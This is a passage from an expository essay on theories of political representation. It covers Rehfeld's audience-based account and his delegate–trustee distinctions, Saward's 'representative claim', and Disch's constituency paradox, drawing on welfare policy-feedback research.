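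Rehfeld argues that someone is a political representative when the relevant audience, applying its rules of recognition, accepts that this person and not another stands in for a group to perform some function. The *function* is the representative's job, such as voting on laws or negotiating a treaty. The *audience* is the people who must recognize someone as the representative for that job to get done, so it varies with the function. The rules of recognition usually specify who is eligible (the *qualified set*), who chooses (the *selection agent*), and how they choose (the *decision rule*).

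| Term | A member of the US House of Representatives | Libya's trade delegate under Gaddafi |
|---|---|---|
| The represented | the people of a district | the people of Libya |
| Function | voting on federal laws | speaking for Libya on trade |
| Audience | the House | other countries' delegates and the organization's staff |
| Qualified set | inhabitants of the state aged at least 25 who have been citizens for seven years | anyone the government may appoint |
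| Selection agent | the district's voters | Gaddafi's government |
| Decision rule | most votes wins | appointment |

In the democratic case the House is the audience, even though the voters do the choosing, as a disputed election in Indiana shows. In 1984 the state certified Richard McIntyre, a Republican, as the winner in its eighth district by 34 votes. The Constitution makes each chamber of Congress the judge of its own members' elections, and the House, which had a Democratic majority, refused to seat him. It ran its own recount, found the Democrat Frank McCloskey ahead by four votes, and seated him in May 1985. Whether or not the recount was right, McCloskey could vote on laws in the district's name because the other members accepted him. Both parties agreed on the rules, under which the district's voters were the selection agent and the candidate with the most votes won, but they disagreed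 about which candidate had satisfied those rules.

The Libyan delegate's position was similar. The other trade delegates had a rule that a country's recognized government appoints its delegate, and this person represented Libya because they satisfied it. Representation in the House is democratic because the House accepts only people who have won an election, which the trade delegates did not require. For Rehfeld, then, an audience's rules can make representation democratic, but democracy is not part of what representation is.

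Libya's later history fits this account well. In September 2011, after rebels had driven Gaddafi from the capital, the United Nations General Assembly voted 114 to 17 to accept delegates from the rebels' provisional council, which Libyans had not elected either. The Assembly's decision to recognize these delegates was enough to change who represented Libyans at the United Nations.

The case also shows that a representative can be under the authority of someone other than the people represented. The delegate under Gaddafi acted in the name of the Libyan people but answered only to Gaddafi. Anyone who looked for the principal by asking who could dismiss the delegate would have wrongly identified Gaddafi instead of the Libyan people.

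Rehfeld's theory may make representation too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it as identifying representation simply by an audience's acceptance of someone as a representative. Taken literally, this would mean that an impostor with well-forged papers represents Libya until somebody checks them. It seems better to say that the audience's rules determine who the representative is, in which case the impostor never was one and the audience made a mistake. The audience can then be wrong about whether someone meets its rules, though not about what those rules are.

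A more serious difficulty is that the definition does not require a representative to do anything for the represented. A delegate who sleeps through every meeting still represents Libya, though by Pitkin's definition such a delegate would not be representing anyone. Rehfeld can reply that we can call sleeping delegates bad representatives only if we first agree that they are representatives. This seems right for posts that come with credentials and a seat. It is less clearly right for a celebrity who speaks on television for the poor of another continent, because it is not obvious which audience is relevant or what rules it uses.

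Wendy Salkin later developed an audience-based account of informal cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin holds that people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group, for example by relying on their word about what the group's members want. This can happen without their knowledge or over their objections. Salkin says explicitly that such treatment is not authorization, which requires someone to grant power consciously. Like the Libyan delegate, Salkin's representatives have an audience but no mandate from the people they represent.

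### Three questions inside one old distinction

Rehfeld's second article, *Representation Rethought* (2009), is about what representatives do in that role. He argues that the old contrast between delegates and trustees combines three questions whose answers can vary independently.

Suppose Congress is voting on whether to close a naval shipyard that employs thousands of people in one member's district. The member has to decide whether to aim at the good of the whole country or the good of the district. The member also has to decide whose judgment to rely on about what would serve that good, since voters in the district may believe that the yard has a future while the member thinks it is finished. And the member may or may not be swayed by the prospect of losing the next election. Rehfeld calls these questions *aims*, *source of judgment* and *responsiveness*. (Responsiveness here means sensitivity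 to sanctions, and not, as elsewhere in the literature, how far a representative follows people's wishes.)

Burke's trustee aims at the good of the nation, relies on his own judgment and ignores threats. Burke himself supported freer trade with Ireland against the wishes of Bristol's merchants, and gave up the seat in 1780 when it was clear that he would lose. A delegate in the usual sense differs from the trustee on all three points. But a member could believe that closing the yard would be best for the country, reach that view independently, and still oppose the closure for fear of the voters. Neither "trustee" nor "delegate" describes this member. Rehfeld treats aims, judgment and response to threats as three separate questions with two answers each, and names all eight combinations.

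| Whose good | Whose judgment | Response to sanctions | Rehfeld's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone's | own | weaker | Burkean trustee |
| everyone's | someone else's | weaker | civil servant |
| everyone's | own | stronger | Madisonian lawmaker |
| everyone's | someone else's | stronger | Anti-Federalist |
| a part's | own | weaker | volunteer |
| a part's | someone else's | weaker | ambassador |
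| a part's | own | stronger | professional |
| a part's | someone else's | stronger | pared-down delegate |

These are ideal types, and real legislators fall somewhere between them. The names are only partly informative, but some of the types are easy to illustrate. A lawyer in private practice is a "professional" because he or she serves a client rather than the public, uses professional judgment about how to do so, and can lose the client's business. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the American constitution of 1787, wanted representatives who were close to the people and easy to replace.

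The "someone else" whose judgment a representative follows could be a party leader, a church or a panel of experts rather than the voters, since Rehfeld's wording, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "the judgment of a third party". This helps classify the members of Congress in Miller and Stokes's study who deferred to the President on foreign policy and so did not quite fit Burke's model. If they were aiming at the national interest and had little to fear from voters on those issues, they were closer to civil servants than to trustees.

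The scheme also solves an old puzzle about instructions. Suppose voters in the shipyard district tell their member to do whatever the member judges best for the country, without worrying about re-election. The member studies the evidence and votes to close the yard, which most of those voters want to keep open. The puzzle is whether the member is a delegate, for obeying the voters' instructions, or a trustee, for overruling their preference about the yard.

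The puzzle disappears once we distinguish two decisions. The voters' judgment prevailed on how the member should decide, and the member's judgment prevailed on whether to close the yard. The same distinction explains the reverse case, in which a member decides, without asking anyone, that the voters should settle a question and then votes as the voters wish.

This is a problem for measuring representation as Miller and Stokes did. A researcher who compared the member's vote with district opinion on the shipyard would record a mismatch, although the voters got the kind of representation they asked for. To apply the match assumption, the researcher therefore has to specify which preferences matter, those about policies or those about how to be represented. Adding up agreement on individual bills will not settle that. The voters might even be angry about the closure and still think, on reflection,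 that they were right to give the instruction.

Rehfeld also concluded from the three distinctions that representatives have no special ethical obligations simply because they are representatives. He argues this in *Democratic Lawmaking and Political Representation*, an earlier paper that gives the third distinction as one of motivation. In his view, the question of how representatives should vote on legislation reduces to a familiar conflict between democratic authority and substantive justice. A citizen voting in a referendum on the shipyard faces much the same conflict. The citizen has to decide whether to think of the town or the country and whether to trust an expert, although a secret ballot protects them from any sanction. If Rehfeld is right, theorists had been treating a general problem about how to make laws as a special problem about representation.

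### The exchange with Mansbridge

*Representation Rethought* was partly a criticism of Mansbridge's 2003 article, which set out promissory, anticipatory, gyroscopic and surrogate forms of representation. Under Rehfeld's distinctions, a gyroscopic representative combines two traits that need not go together: relying on one's own judgment and being hard to influence with threats.

Two years later, the *American Political Science Review* published a response from Mansbridge and a reply from Rehfeld in the same issue. In *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, Mansbridge (2011) adopted some of Rehfeld's vocabulary. She now described gyroscopic representatives as relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unresponsive to sanctions, and proposed replacing the trustee concept with her selection model. In that model the two traits do go together, because voters largely leave a like-minded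 representative alone.

Mansbridge also objected to Rehfeld's focus on the characteristics of individual representatives. She wanted researchers to study the relationship between representatives and constituents, as well as the larger system both belong to, which includes unelected representatives outside the legislature. A study that only classified each voter's own legislator would miss surrogate representation, for example.

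She was also interested in how people's beliefs about the facts interact with their views about what a representative ought to represent. In the shipyard example, a member who thinks the voters have not heard how few orders the yard has may feel entitled to represent their interests rather than their opinions. That choice is harder to defend if the member learns that the voters know about the orders and want to keep the yard anyway.

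Rehfeld (2011), in *The Concepts of Representation*, replied that the main disagreements were conceptual. He traced them to Pitkin's idea that representation is a "single highly complex concept", and thought it more useful to develop several simpler ones. He preferred concepts that emphasize one side of the relationship, and argued that "promissory" and "anticipatory" could describe an activity of representing but should each emphasize either the representative or the voter. He also warned that building substantive standards into Mansbridge's categories would make them less useful in practice. He wanted concepts that would work outside democracies, which had been the point of the Libyan example.

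There is a good case for having separate terms for representatives who look ahead to voters' judgment and voters who look back at representatives' records. The members of Congress whom Miller and Stokes interviewed expected voters to judge them on their records, but few voters were doing so. If "anticipatory representation" requires both sides, this situation doesn't qualify, and researchers need another way to describe it, which separate terms would provide.

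The two also differed over categories with no known examples. Rehfeld rejected the view that concepts should follow observed regularities, and argued that failing to find an example of one of his types is no reason to discard it. This also seems right, at least for a scheme meant to separate traits that usually occur together. If nearly all self-reliant legislators are unresponsive to sanctions, that is a fact worth explaining, and stating it requires separate terms for the two traits.

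Mansbridge has the stronger argument about persuasion. A description of the legislator's habits and the voters' opinions could be the same whether the legislator followed the district or persuaded it. To tell which happened, a researcher has to study the interactions between the legislator and the voters.

### Why Rehfeld is not a constructivist about preferences

Rehfeld's audiences check whether a claimant satisfies their rules, while Saward's respond to a portrayal of what some group is like and what it needs. Readers often group the two because Rehfeld makes an audience's acceptance decisive and Saward also gives audiences a central role.

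In Rehfeld's theory, an audience makes somebody a representative by accepting them as one. When the General Assembly accepted the new Libyan delegates, it changed who represented Libya, and it could do so without changing what Libyans wanted. One could call this constructivism about the representative's status, though not about the represented, because the status depends on the audience's acceptance.

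Rehfeld's *The Concept of Constituency* (2005) proposes assigning each American voter, at random and for life, to a constituency spread across the whole country. Each constituency would be a small copy of the nation, so its representative would have reason to pursue the nation's good. The law would create these groups, but Rehfeld's argument about the representative's incentives doesn't require representation to change what their members want.

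Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, finds that Rehfeld and Saward also differ in method. He takes Rehfeld as the model of a "semantics-first" approach, which assumes that representatives exist and looks for the conditions someone must meet to be one. Rehfeld wrote in 2017 that a concept of "representative" should help explain why Edward Kennedy was the representative of Massachusetts in 1984 and Rehfeld's mother Beverly was not. On this approach, the question has a correct answer, which the theory has to get right. Saward's approach is "pragmatics-first" and starts from what people are doing when they claim that someone represents someone else.

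Rehfeld states his position on preferences in a footnote to *Representation Rethought*. He treats preferences as fixed in the analysis and holds that the core problems would remain even if preferences could change. So while he detaches authority from the concept of representation, he does not deny the priority assumption or abandon the idea that laws in a democracy should correspond in some way to what citizens want. His three distinctions are meant to clarify what that correspondence requires of a lawmaker.

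He is right that much of the problem survives. A member voting on the shipyard must still choose whose good to pursue and whose judgment to trust, wherever the voters' opinions came from. But changeable preferences are a bigger problem for the scheme than he admits in the footnote, because they make it hard to say whose judgment a legislator is using. Suppose one of the legislators in Broockman and Butler's experiment decides alone that a pension plan is a good idea, wins over the district by letter, and then votes for the plan because the district wants it. On the day of the vote, the legislator is relying on the voters' judgment, but over the whole year the judgment was the legislator's own, because the opinion that voters gave in the polls came from the legislator's letters.

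## Saward: representation as a contestable claim (2006–2014)

Michael Saward, a political theorist then at the Open University in Britain, argued in *The Representative Claim* (2006) that anyone who speaks for a group has to portray it, and that theorists had mostly ignored these portrayals. A legislator who writes to voters about pensions, for instance, usually also describes the voters, perhaps as hard-working families who worry about old age. Saward built a theory of representation on such descriptions and developed it in a 2010 book of the same title.

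His main target was Pitkin, who had separated "acting for" people, as a representative does, from passively "standing for" them, as a flag or map does. Saward thinks this division leaves something out. Somebody has to design a flag and wave it, and politicians and their speechwriters likewise spend much of their time producing images of the people they speak for. Producing these images is an activity, so it isn't "standing for" people, but it isn't quite "acting for" them either. According to Saward, Pitkin treated the people who make such images as mere suppliers of information, much as a landscape painter might inform viewers of how many trees were in a field.

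Saward argues that Pitkin takes the represented as given, like trees that are already there to be counted, and asks only what the representative should be like or do. This is a little unfair, since Pitkin required only that people's wishes be "potentially there". Saward also concedes in a note that she discussed the making of political symbols, though he says she did so only to play it down. She had a reason to, since fascism was her extreme case of leaders winning acceptance by working on their followers' beliefs. But he is right that a definition of representing as acting in people's interest needs some account of how anyone arrives at a description of that interest, and Pitkin says little in her book about who supplies that description.

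### The five parts of a claim

Saward defines a *representative claim* as a claim to represent the interests of someone or something, or to know what represents those interests. In the general form of such a claim, a maker presents to an audience a subject that stands for an object, and the object is related to a referent.

The *maker* is whoever produces the claim, such as a candidate, a party or a speechwriter. The *subject* is the person or thing that the maker presents as the representative. A candidate who says "I speak for this town" is both maker and subject, but the two can differ, as when a journalist claims that a singer speaks for the young. The *object* is the constituency as the claim portrays it, and the *referent* is the actual people, including everything about them that the portrayal leaves out. The *audience* is the people to whom the maker offers the claim, who may accept,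 reject or ignore it.

| Part | Michael Howard's election campaign, 2005 | A claim that the singer Bono stands for indebted countries |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Howard and his advisers | whoever says this about him |
| Subject | Howard and his party | Bono |
| Object | a British people deeply worried about immigration | the needs of societies burdened by debt |
| Referent | the people of Britain | the people of those countries |
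| Audience | British voters | Western politicians |

Politicians describe their constituents as honest, patriotic, worried or angry. Saward insists that such a description, even if accurate, is only a picture of the constituency, just as a Rembrandt self-portrait is only a picture of Rembrandt. Any picture is also partial, because it selects some features of the people and leaves out others that another politician might have stressed.

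A representative claim is therefore always two claims, one about the constituency and one about the would-be representative. If I persuade you that you have characteristic X, I can then present myself as having a quality Y that suits it. For example, a candidate who convinces a town that its real problem is neglect by the capital can then present his lifelong residence there as a qualification to represent it.

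In the British general election of May 2005, the Conservative Party under Michael Howard campaigned with posters that read "Are you thinking what we're thinking?" One of them added that it wasn't racist to impose limits on immigration. The slogan is a clear example of what Saward describes, since the party told voters what was on their minds and invited them to recognize themselves. In Saward's account, Howard and his advisers portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, and the vote did not substantially support this portrayal. The Conservatives gained about thirty seats, but Labour won a third term with a majority of 66.

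Saward uses the case to show that claim-makers can fail, and it does show that a major party with professional advisers can offer the country a portrait of itself and still lose. But an election result is poor evidence of which part of the claim voters rejected. A voter could have agreed that the British were worried about immigration, and shared the worry, but thought Howard was the wrong person to deal with it or cared more about the economy. Polls during the campaign put the Conservatives ahead of Labour on immigration and behind on the economy, so quite a few voters probably did think something like this. Immigration was also one of the main arguments for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum, which Leave won. Howard may have noticed a concern before it decided a vote, or his campaign may have helped a little to form it, and the 2005 result doesn't show which.

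### Why interests have to be "read in"

Saward says a district's interests are not single and obvious, so a representative has to "read in" an interpretation of them and cannot simply "read off" the interests and act on them.

Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 60 own their homes, 60 commute to the city by train and 60 care for an elderly parent. A candidate can call it a town of homeowners, commuters or carers, and each description is true of a majority. Each suggests a different priority: property tax, the railway or social care. As few as 20 people might be both homeowners and commuters. In that case, 40 of the 60 commuters rent, and a candidate who speaks for "homeowners like you" is not addressing them. A survey could establish these numbers, but not which description a representative should use.

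This does not yet threaten the priority assumption as it applies to individuals. Even if every voter in the town had fixed preferences, the candidate would still have to choose how to portray the town as a whole. Ferejohn had encountered a version of this problem when he found that voters can control a politician only if they settle on a common standard.

Saward makes a stronger argument, that representatives have to "mould, shape, and in one sense create" what they represent, and that a claim is partly meant to make a potential audience conscious of itself as an audience. For this to happen, people in the town would have to accept the candidate's picture of them and begin to think of themselves as commuters, perhaps wanting things as commuters that they had not wanted before. Saward's article gives no evidence of how often this happens, since it relies mainly on other theorists, analogies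 with art and brief examples. The experiments and repeated surveys on persuasion support his argument better than his article does, although a change in someone's view on state pensions is much smaller than a change in their sense of what group they belong to.

Saward argues that delegates and trustees share the priority assumption, because both suppose that the constituents have a definite set of interests that the representative can come to know. In the town of 100 voters, the delegate who commissions a poll has to decide whether to ask about trains or about care, and the trustee has to decide which of the town's several goods to call the good of the town. (The trustee may find this easier to overlook, having nobody to ask.)

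Researchers also choose how to portray a constituency. Miller and Stokes distinguished a district's opinion from its member's perception of that opinion, which is close to Saward's distinction between referent and object, but they treated a gap between the two as the member's inaccuracy. They had themselves chosen to describe each district by its average position on three broad issues, and a different choice would have produced a different portrayal. Other people could at least check their description, unlike "good honest folk". Saward sometimes writes as though portrayals differed only in how many people accept them, and he warns against holding political claims to a strong standard of truth. He does allow that facts are facts, and a candidate who called this a town of fishermen would be wrong.

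Saward suggests in passing that the principal–agent model might be turned upside down, with the representative as principal and the constituency as agent, since constituents have to live up to the representative's picture of them. He quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought it about as true that the spokesman creates the group as that the group creates the spokesman. The reversal works better as an account of who sets the standard than of who can dismiss whom, because politicians cannot remove their voters. A politician who persuades voters to want what a lobby wants, for example, sets the standard by which those voters then judge the politician's record. Saward settles for the milder idea that representatives and constituents form each other.

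### What is left of the actual people

In *Making representations*, his contribution to the *Critical Exchange on Michael Saward's the representative claim* (2012), Simon Thompson asked why Saward's theory needs a referent if claims create their objects. He found that Saward's book described the referent in three ways: as everything else that the object is or might be, as the thing itself rather than a picture of it, and as a group of people who materially exist. Thompson thought the first description useful because it allows rival accounts of the same constituency. He considered the other two an "unnecessary metaphysical flourish", since Saward could say everything he wanted about political argument by talking about rival interpretations. Thompson also observed that the referent rarely appears in Saward's examples. The worked examples in the 2006 article, too, usually name only a maker,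 a subject, an object and an audience.

In a reply that Fossen quotes, Saward said that the referent expresses "the sheer materiality of people and things", as opposed to the meanings that various people place on them. This mostly restates what Thompson had objected to. Saward's own account of how claims fail contains a better answer. He says that a constituent can always turn on the claim-maker and ask, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A constituent who asks this is comparing the claim-maker's portrait of them with something outside it, so the theory needs to include people as well as portraits of them. It doesn't need a view on whether we can know those people without interpreting them, and on that point Thompson's complaint seems fair.

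This matters for the priority assumption, because a voter who rejects a portrait must already have some idea of what they are like or what they want. Saward's account therefore requires some wants to exist before any particular claim, but those wants can come from earlier claims. Someone who disliked Howard's picture of the British in 2005 may have spent thirty years in a trade union whose leaders taught them to see themselves as a worker first. The standard picture requires wants that do not depend on representation at all.

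### Limits on the claim-maker

Saward argues that claim-makers have to build their claims from what he calls ready-mades, ideas and phrases that the audience already understands, such as "I am one of you" or "he's an expert and knows what will work". Even a claim that people find new has to repeat much that is familiar. In a country where voters expect politicians to provide for their own supporters, for example, candidates will present themselves as generous patrons, though they can vary the role somewhat. Saward counts electoral law among these constraints, because rules about districts and voting are also settled conventions that shape which claims make sense.

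Thompson illustrates these limits with votes for women. In one society, people might be unable even to conceive of the idea. In another, they could conceive of it, but nearly everyone would think it absurd because they believe women are incompetent and already represented by their fathers and husbands. In a third, it would be plausible to say that no difference between men and women justifies giving the vote only to men. Thompson doubts that anyone could describe from within a culture what that culture makes impossible to represent, but he accepts the milder point that a culture can make some claims implausible. He adds that claim-makers can reshape the available cultural material as well as draw on it. The limits a politician faces today are therefore partly the work of earlier campaigners. They still constrain the politician, who usually has only a few years to work with, but they are not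 independent of representation.

Audiences are the other constraint. Politicians generally try to fix the meaning of what they say about people, but Saward thinks they can never entirely succeed, because somebody can always dispute the description or turn it against the politician. Opponents of President Clinton's health plan did this to his description of Americans as insecurely insured.

People may find it easier to reject a claim when they notice it. Saward hypothesizes that people make claims openly when the claims are new or controversial and leave them implicit when they are familiar. The anti-globalization demonstrators in Genoa had to say that they stood for the world's oppressed, whereas a member of parliament hardly needs to claim to represent the district, because the office already implies it. If Saward is right, people argue for the claims that most need it, but claims made by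 those in established positions often go unexamined.

Saward also acknowledges that claims can harm the people they portray. Someone who speaks for a group can take over its voice and make its members' absence from politics seem natural or even necessary. People with good access to the media and public institutions can use claims as weapons against those without it. A charity that raises money by describing refugees as helpless, for example, gives television producers little reason to invite a refugee to explain the asylum system.

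Saward answers that people can be silenced as members of a group only if they have been given an identity as members, and that they may then use this identity to object. Disabled people did something like this when they took up a category that doctors and officials had applied to them and organized under the slogan "Nothing about us without us". But this took organization and an audience, and a description can silence people for a long time before they have either. Saward (2016) acknowledges this difficulty in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* when he discusses Aboriginal Australians. They can vote, but he describes a long history in which the national story left them out and other people's unsympathetic descriptions of them dominated public debate. He also cites a study of the national representative bodies that Aboriginal people elected, which failed partly because the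 government had created and funded them, so official spokesmen don't necessarily give a group a voice that its members recognize as theirs.

### Acceptance as a test

Saward meant the 2006 article to explain representation, not to say when it is good. He thought a claim was in principle neither good nor bad. He even wrote that, seen this way, representation does not exist and there are only claims and people's reactions to them.

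Severs (2010), in *Representation as claims-making*, compared the article with Pitkin's book and argued that Saward's emphasis on performance risked neglecting responsiveness to people's wishes. One could analyse Howard's campaign into its five parts without asking whether he would have done what voters wanted. Severs suggested bringing responsiveness into Saward's framework, rather than going back to Pitkin, by looking at how far the claims of elected representatives agree with those of unelected ones. If a minister says that pensioners are mainly afraid of crime, and a pensioners' association says that they are mainly afraid of heating bills, there is reason to suspect that at least one of them is not responding to pensioners' concerns.

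This idea is attractive partly because researchers could use it without assuming that pensioners have a fixed list of wants. But agreement would be much weaker evidence than disagreement. The minister and the association might agree because both had listened to pensioners, or because the association depends on the minister for its grant.

Saward's own standard, set out in the 2010 book, is acceptance. *Making Representations*, a later conference paper, summarizes his argument that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. The decision belongs to the people whom the claim is about. Political theorists may study whether and in what circumstances those people have accepted it, but should not overrule them. In the 2016 article, Saward adds that acceptance has to be intentional and voluntary, without threats or undue burdens,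 and that there is no place for an independent standard of what makes a good representative. The conditions are better when there are many claims of different kinds, people have equal access to the means of making them, and claimants respond to challenges, which others are encouraged to make. We can be more sure what it means when few people accept a claim in an open society than when nearly everyone appears to accept one in a closed society.

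The test is fairly easy to apply to elected politicians, because a reasonably free election gives voters a clear way to accept or refuse. It is harder to apply to people like Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many Africans who had no voice. He added, "They haven't asked me to represent them," but hoped they were glad that he did. Thompson thought Bono should first consider whether these people could speak for themselves, and then whether he could help them do so. He should go on speaking for them only if neither was possible, and should then try to find out whether they were happy with his picture of them. Thompson argued that if representatives help to form the people they represent, they owe those people more accountability than elections provide.

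Bono's case also makes it important to say whose acceptance counts. Wilker raises this question in *Who is the Relevant Audience?* about Saward's theory, which gives audiences the authority to accept or reject claims. Saward's 2006 article often treats the audience and the constituency as the same group, which does little harm in an election, where voters are both. But Western finance ministers may listen to Bono and cancel a country's debt without anyone in that country having heard of him. Bono would then be an effective spokesman, and in Rehfeld's terms perhaps even a representative, but he would fail a test that requires the people he spoke for to accept his claim. Saward later insisted on acceptance by the appropriate constituency, which deals with this case but leaves open who belongs to the constituency when that is the matter in dispute.

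Where governments do not let people openly accept or refuse claims to represent them, Saward proposes a second-best judgement, which is to favour claimants who are working to bring about freer conditions. His examples are the Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, who campaigned for marginalized groups and was killed for it, and Aung San Suu Kyi's movement against military rule in Myanmar. Myanmar's later history shows a weakness in this test, because both a campaign for freer conditions and the acceptance that follows it can leave some people out. Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election, in which most of the Rohingya minority could not vote, and in 2019 she defended the country at the International Court of Justice against the charge of committing genocide against them.

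Other critics wanted a firmer standard. Severs and Suzanne Dovi called in 2018 for a return to the ethics of representation, and Christopher Lord and Johannes Pollak had already asked how anyone using a theory like Saward's could tell legitimate claims from preposterous ones. Saward replied that such critics too easily assume a viewpoint above or outside the practices that produce representation. This reply is not fully convincing, because his own test needs such a viewpoint too. Voters can decide whether to accept a claim, but somebody else has to judge whether they have heard enough competing claims for their acceptance to mean much. Saward makes that judgement as a democrat, using standards of openness and equality that he does not ask the constituency to approve.

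Saward's 2014 article on "shape-shifting representation" argued, according to Fossen, that representatives often present themselves differently in different settings. A member of Congress might appear as the loyal servant of the shipyard when visiting it and as an independent guardian of the national budget in Washington. Saward did not think this wrong in itself, and a politician with several kinds of constituent could hardly avoid it. But if the shipyard workers accept one version and taxpayers elsewhere accept the other, the member's supporters have accepted incompatible accounts of the member's role.

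The acceptance test has a deeper weakness when the claimant has helped to form the people who accept. The voters who moved towards their legislators' positions after receiving a letter did so voluntarily, and opponents were free to send letters of their own. If those voters now say that the legislator speaks for them, their answer counts in the legislator's favour under the test, although the letter may be partly responsible for it. Saward's conditions help, since Druckman found in experiments that people are harder to sway when they hear opposing descriptions of a problem. But rivals don't always offer opposing descriptions. In the town of 100 voters, both parties might decide it is safest to call it a town of homeowners. The voters could then choose freely between two candidates, but the 40 who rent would still not have heard anyone claim to speak for them.

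## Disch: constituencies formed by being represented (2011–2021)

Someone who applies Saward's test assesses claims one at a time, and may not notice that nobody has made a claim for the town's 40 renters. Lisa Disch, a political theorist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know why some people come to act as a group with a common interest while others in much the same position do not. She looked for the answer mainly in how political systems work. She had come to the question through a dispute about whether voters are competent.

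### Blaming the expectation

Disch calls this dispute "the dilemma of democratic competence". The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, representatives should respond to preferences that people formed before anyone represented them.
2. Most people form their political preferences in response to parties, politicians and journalists, and may change them when the messages change.
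3. So most people do not come to politics with the kind of preferences that representatives should respond to.
4. So most people are not competent to play their part, and elections give them only the appearance of control.

Disch accepts the second step, which research on opinion and framing supports well. She rejects the first, and without it the argument gives no reason to blame voters.

Disch needs a reason to think that the expectation is wrong, as well as evidence that real voters fail to meet it. People can hold a standard that nobody meets. We still value honesty, for example, even though everyone lies sometimes.

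She has offered at least two. One is that people normally form opinions with help from others. In an interview published in Czech as *Reprezentace je narativ, nikoliv fakt* ("Representation is a narrative, not a fact") (Disch, Broučková and Bíba 2025), she compares this to copying and says she did not want to treat it as cheating. Voters who could not write an essay about health insurance can still vote sensibly by following a party or commentator they respect, though this is reassuring only if they have chosen well whom to follow.

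Her other reason is that the expectation would benefit the rich. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Disch says that large numbers of people rarely organize themselves, and that the wealthiest are the most likely to do so, when they feel that their property is under threat. A representative who waits for demands to arise unprompted will therefore hear mostly from them. This is the better argument, because it gives even someone who dislikes copying a reason to want politicians to stir up demands among everyone else.

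### The constituency paradox

A representative has to speak as if a group with an interest already existed, although the group and the interest may take shape only because somebody speaks for them. Disch (2012) calls this the constituency paradox in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*. In her 2021 book, *Making Constituencies*, she writes that representation has to start from "constituencies and interests that can take shape only by its means".

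Disch's example in the Democracy Paradox interview is leaded petrol. Few Americans in the early 1970s worried about the lead in their fuel. Other people worried about it on their behalf and got them to accept paying more for unleaded. A politician who said in 1970 that drivers wanted the lead taken out would have been mostly wrong. Twenty years later the same claim would have been much closer to the truth, partly because people had made it when it was still mostly wrong.

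Disch traces the idea to Pitkin, whose account of representation she calls "quasi-performative". In the philosophy of language, a performative utterance brings about the thing it describes, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. Speaking for a constituency only partly works like this, because the people concerned may not respond. Disch told Gentile Fusillo (2022), in *Seeing Like a Representative*, that constructivists do not think politicians make constituencies up. In her view, representation turns what might have been a mere aggregate of people into a group by giving it a name, a struggle, a benefit or a burden.

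One of her examples is "We are the 99%", the slogan of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests. She notes that it was false as a statement about world incomes, since the protesters lived in a rich country. But it let people with little else in common place themselves on the same side of a conflict.

The paradox is less severe if we consider how groups form over time. If a campaigner organizes the town's renters this year, next year's councillor will have a renters' association to answer to. The account is strictly circular only if a group must exist before anyone speaks for it and also can't exist until someone does.

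The problem of how to evaluate political claims remains. In a conference abstract with the same title as the 2012 article, Disch observes that nobody minds if a work of fiction has no original in the world. It is more disconcerting when a political claim helps to form the group it is supposed to reflect, because we can no longer check the claim simply by comparing it with the group.

### What recipients learned from two welfare programmes

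Governments also form constituencies through the laws they pass, by deciding who gets what and how officials treat people. Political scientists call the effects of existing policies on later politics *policy feedback*. In *The Consequences of Public Policy for Democratic Citizenship*, Mettler and Soss (2004) argue that policies can shape what people believe and want, how they see themselves and others, and whether they take part in politics. Disch relies heavily on this research, especially Joe Soss's comparison of two American programmes.

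Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor families with children until Congress replaced it in 1996. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays people who can no longer work, provided they have paid payroll taxes for long enough. For *Lessons of Welfare*, Soss (1999) interviewed about fifty clients at length, roughly half from each programme. He asked about their dealings with the agency and about government in general.

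AFDC clients depended on caseworkers who seemed free to decide what happened to their benefits and who asked demeaning questions about their private lives. Many concluded that complaining was useless and might be risky. SSDI clients dealt with a more distant agency that applied clearer rules, and they usually found it responsive when they raised a problem. Soss found that clients of each programme formed beliefs about whether asserting themselves was wise and would work, then treated their experience as evidence of how government works in general. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Discussion Questions for 17.317, U.S. Social Policy*, AFDC recipients came to think that the whole of government was like "the welfare".

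According to the same notes, being on AFDC raised recipients' *internal efficacy* (their confidence in their ability to understand and take part in politics) but lowered their *external efficacy* (their belief that government responds to people like them). This supports Disch's case against blaming voters, because recipients who stayed out of politics did not necessarily think they were incapable of taking part.

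One objection is that the two groups differed to begin with. SSDI clients had work histories, and many AFDC clients were single mothers with little money and no free time. Lawrence Mead, a political scientist who favours stricter welfare programmes, wrote that such findings may "reflect the people who enter programs rather than what the program does". Soss tried to address this objection by also studying Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children that encourages parents to help run local centres. Head Start parents resembled AFDC clients in many ways, and some were AFDC clients, but they drew more hopeful lessons about participating. However, parents who join a Head Start council may already be unusually willing to speak up.

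Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, ran a more demanding test using a large survey of families. It recorded personal circumstances that ordinary political surveys mostly leave out, such as drug abuse and domestic violence, which might lead someone to claim welfare and also keep them out of politics. They compared Head Start, public housing and the stricter cash programme that replaced AFDC, all of which serve people with low incomes. They also compared states that ran the cash programme differently. The effects on civic and political engagement remained after these checks, and tended to be more positive where recipients had a say in decisions or some protection from arbitrary ones.

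These families weren't randomly assigned to programmes, though, so some of the difference may still come from the people who enrolled. A later study, *Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, describes this as a continuing difficulty for the field and says the better-controlled evidence had so far come only from Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The direction of the effect Soss described seems fairly well supported, but its size is much less certain.

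### How "welfare mothers" became a group

The history of AFDC also shows how a law can divide people who were in much the same position. Congress created the programme in 1935 largely for widows. In 1939 it added survivors' benefits to Social Security, and widows of insured workers gradually moved to those. The mothers who remained on AFDC were increasingly divorced, deserted or unmarried.

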